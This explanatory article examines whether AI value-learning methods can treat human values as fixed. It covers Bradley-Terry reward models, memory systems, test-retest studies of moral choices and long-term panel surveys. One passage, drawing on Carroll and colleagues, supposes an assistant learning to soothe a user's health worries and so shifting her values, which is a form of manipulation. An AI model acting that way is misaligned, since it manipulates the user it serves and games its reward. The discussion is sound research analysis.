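# Are human values and norms stable enough for AI systems to model them as fixed?

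## How AI systems estimate what people value, and what treating values as fixed assumes

Value learning is the branch of AI research that uses what people choose, say and do to estimate what they want. Companies adjust language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, towards answers that human judges prefer. A video service ranks its catalogue by what each viewer watched before, and a personal AI assistant keeps notes on its user's tastes and plans. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, depends heavily on these estimates.

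Most of these methods pool old and new evidence about a person or population and search for the single set of values that best explains all of it. They assume that all the data reflect one unchanging set of values, which researchers call stationarity, or more plainly, the fixed-values assumption. Taken literally, the assumption is false, since people and societies change. It may still be accurate enough, depending on how much they change over the period the data cover and on what causes the change.

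### Preferences, values and norms

A preference is a ranking of options, such as salad over a burger or a short answer over a long one. People show their preferences through choices or statements. Tan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that a ranking shows which option someone prefers but not why.

Values supply many of those reasons. A value is a broad, lasting priority, such as security or fairness, that guides many preferences. In *Understanding values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) describes values as desirable goals that apply across situations and that each person ranks by importance. His theory has ten values, including security, achievement and benevolence, and most decisions involve a trade-off between several of them. On this account, a person's values can change when their ranking shifts, even if no value appears or disappears.

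A norm is a group's shared expectation about how its members should behave. People who follow a norm typically expect others to follow it and believe that others approve. These expectations and beliefs make norms hard to infer from behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of the Ik, a people whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied during a famine. Hunters went out alone so that nobody could expect them to share the catch. An observer would have seen almost no sharing, even though the norm of sharing explained the hunters' behaviour.

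AI systems observe choices, statements and other behaviour, which are evidence about preferences, and have to infer values and norms from them. This inference is uncertain because different values can produce the same behaviour, as Tzeng and Dignum (2025) note in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*. The same value can also lead to opposite positions. Concern for the community can lead one person to defend a polluting factory for its jobs and another to oppose it for its pollution. A system that sees someone's choices change, or stay the same, therefore cannot be sure that their values did the same.

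### One estimate, step by step

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that and order fast food. Her case becomes an estimation problem if we add some invented numbers. Suppose the assistant offers Alice a salad or a burger at lunch on ten days in January and ten days in June, and records each choice.

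The standard tool for such data is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. It gives every option a score and turns the difference between two scores into the probability of a choice:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. The probability never reaches 100% because the formula allows for noise, which is variation in answers that doesn't come from a change in values. Inattention or a close call can cause it.

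Estimation uses the formula in reverse, to find scores from recorded choices. For each set of candidate scores, a computer calculates the probability of every recorded choice and multiplies these probabilities together. It keeps the scores that give the largest product, which statisticians call maximum likelihood estimation. With only two options, A and B, the best estimate of the gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the number of times A was chosen to the number of times B was chosen. The table adds a second user, Ben, who chose salad six times in each month.

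| Choices used | Salad | Burger | Best-fitting gap | Predicted chance of salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, January only | 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 90% |
| Alice, June only | 3 | 7 | −0.85 | 30% |
| Alice, both months | 12 | 8 | 0.41 | 60% |
| Ben, both months | 12 | 8 | 0.41 | 60% |

Scores are useful because they can predict the outcome of comparisons that nobody has made. If Alice had also chosen a burger over soup on 15 of 20 other occasions, the gap between the burger and soup scores would be 1.10. Adding the 0.40 gap between salad and burger puts salad 1.50 above soup, so the formula predicts that she would pick salad over soup 82% of the time, although she has never faced that choice. An assistant that treats these scores as its target will order Alice the highest-scoring meal, salad, even in a month when she picks the burger seven times out of ten.

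The calculation was correct, but its set-up assumed that values are fixed. It gave "salad" one score, with no date attached, and counted each of the twenty choices equally, whatever its age. The assumption is easy to overlook because it consists of leaving out a variable, time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model, including that preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) and that a single number can capture them, but none of the four mentions time. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) add the date to the score as an extra variable. They observe that methods without it treat changes in preference as noise and "treat outdated data as equally important as fresh data"; their own method gives older choices less weight.

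Ben has a mild, steady liking for salad, while Alice had a strong preference and then the opposite one. Their totals are the same, so the pooled estimate gives them the same score and does not show that Alice changed her mind.

Alice's record has three possible explanations, and they call for different responses. Her June choices might be noise from a few hurried lunches. They might reflect drift, a real change over time in what she values. Or they might reflect influence, a change in her values that would not have happened without the AI system. Carroll and colleagues describe how such influence could arise if an assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice could end up content with the result.

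Dates help with only part of this. If Alice's twelve salads had fallen at random across the two months, a split as lopsided as nine to three would occur about one time in fifty, so the dated record is evidence against noise. But it cannot distinguish drift from influence. Doing so requires some evidence of what Alice would have chosen without the assistant, which her lunch record does not contain.

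### The same step in language models, goal inference and user profiles

Developers of language models use the Bradley-Terry formula at a much larger scale. Judges see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers then train a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are predicted to prefer them, and adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. Most preference training for language models uses reward models of this type, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The training error is an unweighted average over comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, so it doesn't take into account when a judgement was made. It usually leaves out the strength of the judgement too. Some early projects had judges answer on an eight-point scale and then kept only which answer won. A popular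 alternative, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Son and colleagues point out that it also assumes preferences don't change over time.

The pooled preferences usually come from many judges. If the judges hired in spring differ from those hired in autumn, the pooled preferences can change even if no individual's do. Lambert mentions that judges' own preferences also shift as they label many examples in a row, while the model treats each label as independent of the last.

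A second family of methods infers goals from behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a computer takes a record of a person's actions and looks for a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, that would make those actions sensible. The usual model of how people choose, as Tan and colleagues describe it, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where expected utility is how good the action's results are on average for the person. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Choices are random when β is zero and approach perfect consistency as it grows. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the gap between their expected utilities multiplied by β. If the person's goal changes halfway through the record, a single reward function can fit the whole record only with a smaller gap or a lower β. This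 makes someone who held each goal firmly look like someone who hardly cares or often picks the worse option by mistake.

Assistants that store a user profile often keep notes instead of using a formula. ChatGPT's saved memories, introduced in April 2024, are short entries stored separately from the conversations that produced them. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that deleting a conversation does not automatically delete the memories saved from it. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement of a new memory system, acknowledges that saved memories "tend to go stale over time". The new system revises its notes in the background, so a note that the user plans to visit Singapore in July is changed after July to say that the user went.

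This departs from the fixed-values assumption, but a trip is an easy case because it has an end date. OpenAI says it wants ChatGPT to keep acting on preferences the user has shared, such as being vegetarian. These have no scheduled end, so the system can find out that one has changed only from later evidence, such as a new conversation or a correction by the user. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a study of how language models build up profiles of users, instructed its test models to keep earlier entries "unless the new message directly contradicts them". This wording is meant to imitate deployed memory systems, which tend to retain entries. Under such a rule, a preference stays on file if it fades without the user saying so.

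### Why developers make the assumption anyway

Pooling gives each estimate more data. With Ben's twenty choices, the estimated gap between his two scores has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.46, compared with about 0.65 if he had made ten choices in the same proportion. For someone who has not changed, discarding the older half of the record only makes the estimate less precise. Lambert also puts the cost of a serious effort to collect preference data at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, which is a strong reason to keep last year's data.

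Treating values as fixed also spares developers from choosing between scores from different times. A training process needs one quantity to maximise, so if January's scores differ from June's, someone has to decide which the system should optimise for. Carroll and colleagues show that this question has no easy answer.

Treating values as fixed also keeps the mathematics simple. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, and logistic regression is among the most familiar methods in statistics. Letting the scores change over time would require choosing how fast they can change, which adds another possible source of error. The same text cautions that using the Bradley-Terry model does not imply that human values really are single numbers, and recommends treating the model as a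 local approximation. The fixed-values assumption should be treated the same way. Tan and colleagues, who criticize the assumption, accept that it is reasonable when an AI system interacts with people over fairly short periods and those interactions can be separated from their wider social setting.

Some evidence suggests that pooling often does little harm. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) traced 1,554 sustained patterns of interest through a million records of what people engaged with online. In 77% of them the user kept returning to the same category, and in 13% the interest faded. However, these figures concern topics of interest, which are very different from values in Schwartz's sense, and what people engage with online depends partly on what a platform shows them.

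### What the word "stable" leaves open

Whether people's values count as stable depends on the period considered. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as lasting about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Few people's priorities change much in that time. But the trained model stays in use long after the last delivery, so the relevant period runs from the oldest judgement in the data to the last day someone relies on the model. OpenAI describes time horizons of several years for ChatGPT's memory.

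A claim that values are stable must also specify whether it concerns a person's choices, the values behind them, or a society's norms. Alice's lunch choices could change because she read something new about nutrition, even if health mattered to her as much as before. Societies can also change differently from the people in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that norms can change quickly and that old patterns often collapse abruptly; for example, smoking in public without asking permission went from ordinary to unacceptable. Evidence of stability at one of these levels therefore doesn't establish stability at another. A system that recommends lunch and one that moderates political speech depend on stability at different levels.

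It also matters whether the AI system itself influences people's values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, build a mathematical model in which four forces act on a person's values: the person's own exploration, the influence of friends and neighbours, lessons from changing circumstances, and the AI assistant. The assistant pushes the user's values towards its record of what they valued before. Influence in this model can hold values in place as well as move them, so a population of assistant users whose stated values barely change from year to year might have changed a good deal without their assistants.

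## Experiments that put the same questions to the same people again

A direct way to test whether values are fixed is a test-retest study, in which psychologists ask people a question, wait, and ask it again. Most of the recent studies last between a few days and three months, about as long as a company takes to collect a batch of preference data. Even over such short periods, many people change some of their answers. It is hard to tell why, because noise can produce a changed answer as easily as a drift in values can.

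### Who should get the kidney

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to choose which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient: child dependents, years of life gained from the transplant, daily drinks before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, expected working hours, years on the waiting list and the chance of rejecting the organ. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. The researchers invited everyone to five sessions, about two days apart on average.

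Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and swapped the patients between left and right to make participants less likely to recognise a pair. In the two easiest pairs, seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, while in the two hardest they split four to four.

The study's first measure, response instability, is the share of times a participant chose the patient they picked less often in a repeated pair. Someone who saw a pair ten times and chose patient A eight times has a response instability of 20%. The average ranged from 6% to 20% depending on the pair, and it was lower for the easy pairs.

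These figures come from the 404 of 1,410 recruits who completed at least three usable sessions; 1,227 had passed the attention checks, and 132 completed all five sessions. People who keep coming back may be more careful than those who leave, in which case the figures understate how often people in general change their answers. The period was also short. Participants who finished took just over eight days on average, and nobody's sessions were meant to span more than two weeks. The choices were hypothetical, and Keswani and colleagues point out that medical professionals might choose differently.

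Two earlier, smaller experiments gave similar results. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, held up to ten sessions over two weeks and analysed 19 participants in the first experiment and 52 in the second. Participants departed from their usual choice about 1% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, and 10% to 14% of the time when a pair of patients divided the group. Only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six repeated pairs. Accidental clicks explain little of this, because participants in the second experiment were asked to confirm each choice and went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases.

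### How much change noise can produce by itself

Suppose a participant's values never change, and she chooses patient A over patient B with a probability of 0.9 whenever she sees that pair. In the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a fixed gap of 2.2 between her scores for the two patients. If she sees the pair ten times, she will choose B once on average, and she has only a 35% chance of choosing A every time. Her response instability is about 10%, well within the range that Keswani and colleagues found, even though her values haven't changed. Fixed gaps between about 1.4 and 2.8 would reproduce the whole range.

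If researchers ask her only twice, her answers differ when exactly one of them is the exception, which has a probability of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. Studies that ask a question twice would therefore report almost double the instability that the kidney studies would report for the same person.

To find out why answers changed, both research teams estimated how much weight each participant gave to each fact, which yields a score for every patient. Participants were least consistent when their scores for the two patients were close. In Boerstler and colleagues' second experiment, the rank correlation between the gap in scores and the stability of the answer was 0.54 for the pairs that divided the group. Participants also took longer when they departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one pair, for example), which counts against haste as the main explanation.

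Keswani and colleagues found the same link with difficulty, and also that people who weighed more facts were less consistent. They conclude that the instability is more than "random noise" because it is related to how people think about the choice. That is a good argument that inattention doesn't explain all of the instability, but it isn't evidence that anyone's values changed. A person with fixed scores also reverses more often when the scores are close, because the Bradley-Terry probability is nearer to 50%. Slight drift would have the same effect, since a small change in someone's weights can overturn a narrow preference but not a wide one.

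### Comparing whole patterns of choice

The second measure in Keswani and colleagues' study, model instability, uses all 60 answers from a session. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each session and had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 randomly generated comparisons. They then corrected the rate of agreement for the matches that would occur by chance:

agreement score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

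If two models agree on 85% of the comparisons and chance alone would give 50% agreement, the score is 0.7. A score of 1 means identical predictions. Model instability is how far the score falls below 1.

If values drift, models from sessions further apart should agree less. They did, but the correlation between the time gap and the agreement score was only −0.12, so the time gap accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in agreement ranks. With roughly 2,700 pairs of sessions, a correlation this weak can still be statistically significant. The drop in agreement may not reflect a change in values, though, since participants could have settled into a simpler way of answering as they got used to the task.

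The overall level of agreement is harder to interpret, because 60 answers give only a rough estimate of someone's weights. To measure this imprecision, Boerstler and colleagues wrote a rule that allocated kidneys by a fixed list of priorities, starting with who had waited longer, and applied it to the comparisons their participants had seen. They then fitted models to the rule's choices separately for each session. Although the rule never changed, the models from different sessions agreed on only about 89% of new comparisons. The figure was about 80% for the real participants in the second experiment. More than half of the participants' shortfall from perfect agreement would therefore have occurred even if they had been perfectly consistent.

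Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining nine points as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. However, their rule had neither drift nor noise. A person with fixed weights who departs from her usual answer 10% of the time would also produce less consistent models than the rule does. Simulating that person would show how much of the nine points could come from drift rather than noise.

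They also report that models of different people agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so participants agreed with themselves only six percentage points more often than with one another. This comparison makes people look more alike than they are, because the researchers used all of a person's sessions to fit each model they compared between people, but only one session to fit each model they compared between sessions. More data makes a model more accurate, which raises agreement between people relative to agreement between sessions.

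### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues divided their 404 participants at the median on each measure, which gave four groups. The table shows the size of each group and how often a model trained on one session mispredicted a participant's next choices. This model was a neural-network version of the Bradley-Terry model, fitted to each participant separately. The ranges cover models trained on each of the first four sessions.

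| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | Participants | Estimated error just after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | 11–14% |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | 9–23% |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | 9–18% |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | 20–27% |

Participants with stable answers, whether or not their models were stable, relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on and gave more weight to the one they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been tired and saving effort, or may have worked out what mattered to them. The choices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but the answer affects whether an AI system should follow the change. Participants with unstable answers but stable models weighed many facts in much the same way throughout.

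The 153 people who were unstable on both measures weighed the most facts, and their estimated weights moved a lot between sessions. The researchers acknowledge that this apparent drift may reflect more random answers. These participants also answered faster than those who were unstable only on the repeated pairs. The index of how far someone's weights had moved adds up squared changes from session to session, so it can only rise over time, and random answers also raise it. Attendance may also have affected the score that sorted people into stable and unstable models, because that score is a sum over pairs of consecutive sessions, with two terms for someone who came three times and four for someone who came five times. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, people who dropped out early were more likely to count as unstable.

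On average, the individual Bradley-Terry models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The researchers also trained a single model, based on the early language model GPT-2, on half of everyone's answers. Its error rate differed by only 5 percentage points between these two groups, but it was less accurate than the individual models for all four groups. For these choices, pooling different people's answers reduced accuracy more than pooling one person's answers over a few days.

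A higher error rate can occur without drift, because no model can predict when someone will depart at random from her usual answer. An error rate that rises over time is better evidence of drift. Among people who were unstable on both measures, errors increased with the number of choices since training in three of four tests, and the fourth narrowly missed statistical significance. For models trained on the first session, a tenfold increase in the number of choices since training added about 3 percentage points to this group's error rate and a little over 1 point to that of the most stable group. Drift, fatigue or growing familiarity with the task would each produce this pattern, and the effect over these two weeks was small.

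### What repeats within a session can reveal

Showing a pair twice in one session can separate noise from drift. Few people's values change in 22 minutes, so differences between a person's answers within a session are mostly noise. Differences between sessions include the same noise plus any real change.

Let p be the probability that a participant chooses patient A in the first session, and q the probability in a later one. Two answers from the first session differ with a probability of 2p(1 − p), and two from the later session with a probability of 2q(1 − q). One answer from each session will differ with a probability of p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two within-session rates from this last figure leaves a simple result:

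extra disagreement between sessions = (p − q)²

| Chance of choosing A, first and later session | Disagreement within sessions | Disagreement between sessions | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, then 90% | 18% | 18% | 0 points |
| 90%, then 80% | 25% | 26% | 1 point |
| 90%, then 60% | 33% | 42% | 9 points |
| 90%, then 10% | 18% | 82% | 64 points |

A complete reversal is therefore easy to detect, but a modest shift is almost undetectable without a great many repeats. A mood that lasts all day would also make sessions differ, but it would affect neighbouring and distant sessions equally, whereas differences caused by drift should grow with the time between sessions. Noise will also look smaller than it is, because people who remember the answer they gave ten minutes ago will repeat it.

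Keswani and colleagues showed each repeated pair twice per session. Boerstler and colleagues did the same in their second experiment, and said they did so to test stability within sessions. But both teams pooled all the showings of a pair, and neither reports a separate figure for repeats within a session. The 6% to 20% therefore includes both noise and drift. Keswani and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could compare repeats within a session with repeats across sessions.

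### Moral dilemmas and AI answers judged twice

Other moral questions produce similar results. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) asked participants to rate six dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, then to rate them again six to eight days later. On average, 49% of participants changed their rating on a seven-point scale, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from approving of the sacrifice to disapproving or the reverse. People with fixed values would also cross the midpoint about 14% of the time if each answer had an 8% chance of departing from their usual view. The correlation between first and second ratings averaged 0.66, which the researchers found was not unusual compared with retests of other moral questionnaires, so judgments about these dilemmas do not seem especially unstable.

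For AI developers, the most relevant retests involve people who judge AI answers, but such retests are rare. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about them and the other did not. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. Someone who makes her usual choice 80% of the time would agree with herself at that rate (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Three days leave little time for preferences to drift, so noise is the likelier explanation for the changed choices.

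Participants chose the same answer again in 74% of cases when they had called it "much better", and in 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the difference could be due to chance, but it fits the Bradley-Terry model, in which a wider gap between two answers makes the choice between them more reliable. The researchers kept only the stronger preferences for their main tests, which developers could not do if they had recorded only the winning answer.

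In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of AI answers on a 100-point scale. In 20% of the 683 cases where someone had rated two nearly identical exchanges, the scores were at least 15 points apart. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A change in values seems unlikely to explain those ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind. They examined 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical exchange inconsistently, and attributed 25 to people having no real preference and 14 to people forming one on the spot. These cases illustrate the kinds of inconsistency that occur, but can't be used to estimate how often they occur, because the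 researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

If people form some preferences only when asked, repeating a question does more than remeasure a fixed preference with some error. The question's wording can then affect answers as much as the passage of time. In a second collection, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. Ghafouri and colleagues compared requests with the same meaning but different wording, and 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to one version of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

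Noise of this kind may not cancel out in a large dataset. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of this could be an effect of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if careless or undecided people do tend to rate more leniently, a reward model that pools all the ratings will learn a more permissive standard than the consistent raters hold, even if nobody's values change.

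How stable people's answers are depends on the question. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar pairs of AI responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. Judging similarity depends less on personal values than choosing the better response does.

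People's answers can also change because they reinterpret the material. In Shvets (2026), *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the function of each, then did so again months later. The expert put the divisions in much the same places but changed many of the labels. The sequence of functions stayed much the same but started one step earlier or later. A single reader proves little about people in general, but the case shows that someone's answers can change systematically because they read the material differently, with no change in what they value.

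Developers who do collect repeated labels may use them to check the quality of annotators' work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes giving annotators some items twice and basing their pay partly on how often their two labels match. The proposal assumes that a committed annotator will rarely disagree with an earlier label. An honest annotator would fall short of that standard if she faced many close calls or changed her mind on reflection.

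### Thirteen weeks of everyday preferences

The longest of these recent studies, *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), followed 160 people for 13 weeks to measure change in their lives and make a test of AI assistants more realistic. In seven surveys, about two weeks apart, participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. These ranged from spicy food and crowded places to taking risks and helping others at a personal cost. Each time, participants also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later, they reported whether it had happened and rated the six again. The published dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

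Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this definition, 17.5% of 470 completed or ongoing events changed preferences, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.2% to 21.9%. The ratings that moved did so by 3.64 points on average. That average covers only ratings that had already moved by at least three points, so it does not describe a typical event. The 17.5% also depends heavily on the chosen threshold:

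| Smallest move that counts | Share of events that changed preferences |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

The figure shows how often preferences changed after an event, not how often the event caused the change, and some ratings would have moved anyway. If each rating had a 13% chance of moving three points or more for no lasting reason, independently of the others, about 18% of events would meet the definition through noise alone. Large moves also occur without any event. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, the participants who crossed the midpoint moved an average of 3.56 points within about a week, on a scale of the same length. Everyday preferences may be steadier than views on moral dilemmas, so this comparison cannot show that noise explains the whole result.

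Participants reported when planned events were cancelled or delayed, and those cases would have made a better comparison. If preferences moved just as much in those cases, the events that went ahead as planned probably had little effect. Li and colleagues excluded these cases from their estimate and do not report how preferences moved around them. Other researchers could check this in the released dataset, although people whose plans fall through may differ in other ways from those whose plans go ahead.

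The surveys also asked participants to predict their own future ratings. Research on projection bias suggests that people expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they turn out to. Li and colleagues note that their data could test this, but they do not report how accurate the predictions were or how closely people's ratings of the 52 preferences matched from one survey to the next. This leaves a gap in the evidence on economic preferences in particular. The list includes four items on risk and novelty and four on planning, which correspond to the risk and time preferences that economists study, and the dataset has up to seven ratings of each item per person.

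The participants were far from representative of the public. Nearly all were under 40, 80% were single, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. This is a serious limitation for most questions about human values, but it matters less for reward models, which are trained on the judgements of people like these.

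## Surveys that follow individuals for years

Three months is short compared with the years a trained model or user profile can stay in use. Evidence about longer periods comes mainly from panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly, sometimes for decades. These studies also measure values more directly than the experiments on kidneys and everyday tastes, because participants rate their broad priorities. They suggest that most adults keep roughly the same priorities for a decade or more, but that slow, lasting changes also occur amid considerable noise in the responses.

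### How researchers measure values

Most of the panels use Schwartz's ten values, which he arranges in a circle in which neighbouring values serve compatible aims and opposite values conflict. Researchers often combine the ten into four groups:

| Group | Values | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Conservation |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
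| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Self-transcendence |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (care for people close to you) | Self-enhancement |

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) describes the two standard questionnaires of values. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 57 terms from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The Portrait Values Questionnaire is easier to answer. It describes invented people, such as a woman who wants to be very successful, and respondents rate how similar each one is to them.

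Most people rate most values as important, so researchers usually subtract a person's average rating from each of their scores. Someone who gives security a 6 and averages 5 across all the values gets a security score of +1, which shows how much security matters to them relative to their other values. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) had participants pick the most and least important value in each of 21 sets of five, instead of rating them.

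### Rank-order stability and mean-level change

Suppose three people score 1, 2 and 3 on security, and ten years later they score 2, 3 and 4. Everyone has changed, but the person who cared most about security still does. Rank-order stability, the correlation between the two sets of scores, is 1, while the mean-level change is one point. If the first and third people had instead swapped their original scores, the average would have stayed the same and the correlation would be −1.

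The kind of stability that matters depends on what an AI system does with its estimates. Suppose a system estimates how much its users care about security. If the group's average changes but the users' ranking doesn't, the system would still be right about which users care most, but its estimate of the average would be out of date. If the ranking changes while the average stays the same, the estimate of the average would still be right, but the predictions about individuals would be wrong.

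### The main panels

*Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years. It describes value priorities as "highly stable", except for conservation among women, which was most stable at age 50 and less stable at older ages.

Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, surveyed 270 Italians aged 20 to 28 three times, at four-year intervals. The rank-order correlation, averaged over the ten values, was 0.69 for the first interval and 0.77 for the second. Average scores still changed, with conservation, self-transcendence and power becoming more important and achievement less important.

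Two teams have analysed a Dutch panel drawn at random from the population register. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, studied the 1,599 people who answered all seven surveys on values between 2008 and 2020. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, used eleven years of data on 10,860 people aged 25 to 70, who answered about three times on average.

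Smallenbroek and colleagues studied two German panels. One followed 242 peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years, starting at an average age of 28. The other ran from 1990 to 2016 and included 7,833 members of the general population who were about 21 at the start. Only 22% of them provided data across the whole period.

| Panel | Time between surveys | Rank-order correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Young Italians | 4 years | 0.69, then 0.77 (averages) |
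| Dutch, all ages | 1 to 3 years | 0.53 (average) |
| Dutch, all ages | 12 years | 0.44 (average) |
| German peace activists | 3½ years | 0.48 to 0.69 |
| German general population | 2 to 4 years | 0.35 to 0.72 |
| German general population | 9 years | 0.32 to 0.50 |

The Dutch panel measured values less precisely than the Italian one, so the table doesn't show that young Italians have steadier values than Dutch adults. The Dutch survey used an older list of short phrases, which Leijen and colleagues matched to Schwartz's values as well as they could. Its scores for stimulation and power each came from a single phrase ("an exciting life" and "social recognition"). Fewer and vaguer questions make scores noisier, which lowers correlations even if nobody changes.

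The choice of phrases also affects conclusions about average change. Leijen and colleagues found that self-direction became more important to every generation except the oldest, and that achievement did not change. Smallenbroek and Stanciu, using the same panel, found no average change in self-direction and a small decline in achievement. Leijen and colleagues measured self-direction by independence, freedom, self-respect and creativity, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu used creativity and wisdom and counted freedom as part of universalism. The phrases may not explain the whole difference, because Smallenbroek and Stanciu also had a much larger sample and left out the 2020 survey because of the pandemic.

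Researchers disagree about how participants' values changed in New Zealand. Leijen and colleagues write that participants came to value conservation and self-transcendence more over the three years, whereas Smallenbroek and Stanciu write that they came to value both less. Milfont and colleagues report that older participants valued both more than younger ones did, but this compares different people and doesn't show how anyone's values changed.

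### Who changes most

Teenagers' values are less settled than those of most adults. Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, followed 465 high-school students from age 15 to 18. The three-year correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.56 for the 19 values in a more detailed version of Schwartz's theory.

Change in values slows during adulthood. In Leijen and colleagues' study, the average twelve-year correlation was 0.34 for people born between 1980 and 1992, though this figure is imprecise because the group had only 106 members. The correlation was 0.47 for people born between 1946 and 1964. It fell to 0.40 for the oldest generation, which might reflect real change late in life or more trouble with the questions.

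In the German general population, people's average scores on values changed most between their mid-twenties and mid-thirties. Self-enhancement and openness to change fell, and conservation rose. But the survey measured conservation by asking how important it was to have children and a happy partnership. Many people would rate both as more important at 35 than at 21 without caring any more about tradition or social order.

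Smallenbroek and Stanciu found some change at every age. Benevolence and conformity became more important to younger adults and less important to older ones. Universalism rose at every age, by about 0.02 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread) a year. At that rate, it would rise by a fifth of a standard deviation in a decade.

Surveys that question everyone only once cannot show how individuals' values change, because they cannot separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations. Leijen and colleagues found that younger generations valued hedonism more than older ones, but that no generation's score changed over twelve years. A single survey would have made it look as though people lose interest in pleasure as they age. Setionago (2026) points out in *How your personal values change as you age* that a recent survey of 80,814 people has the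 same weakness. That survey also found that older participants gave more importance to respect and less to behaving properly, although both belong to conformity. If individuals change in the same way, their overall conformity scores could stay flat and hide both changes.

Evidence on whether life events change values is mixed. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite studies in which values changed after migration, after having children and after terrorist attacks. In *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife*, Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle (2014) followed middle-aged adults for nine years and found no link between the events they reported and changes in their values. People also partly choose many life events. Those who already care a great deal about family may be more likely to have children, so comparing parents with non-parents will not isolate the effect of parenthood.

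Lake and colleagues surveyed 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart, and found that the more important a value was to someone, the more stable it tended to be. An estimate of a person's most important values should therefore stay accurate for longer than an estimate of their less important ones.

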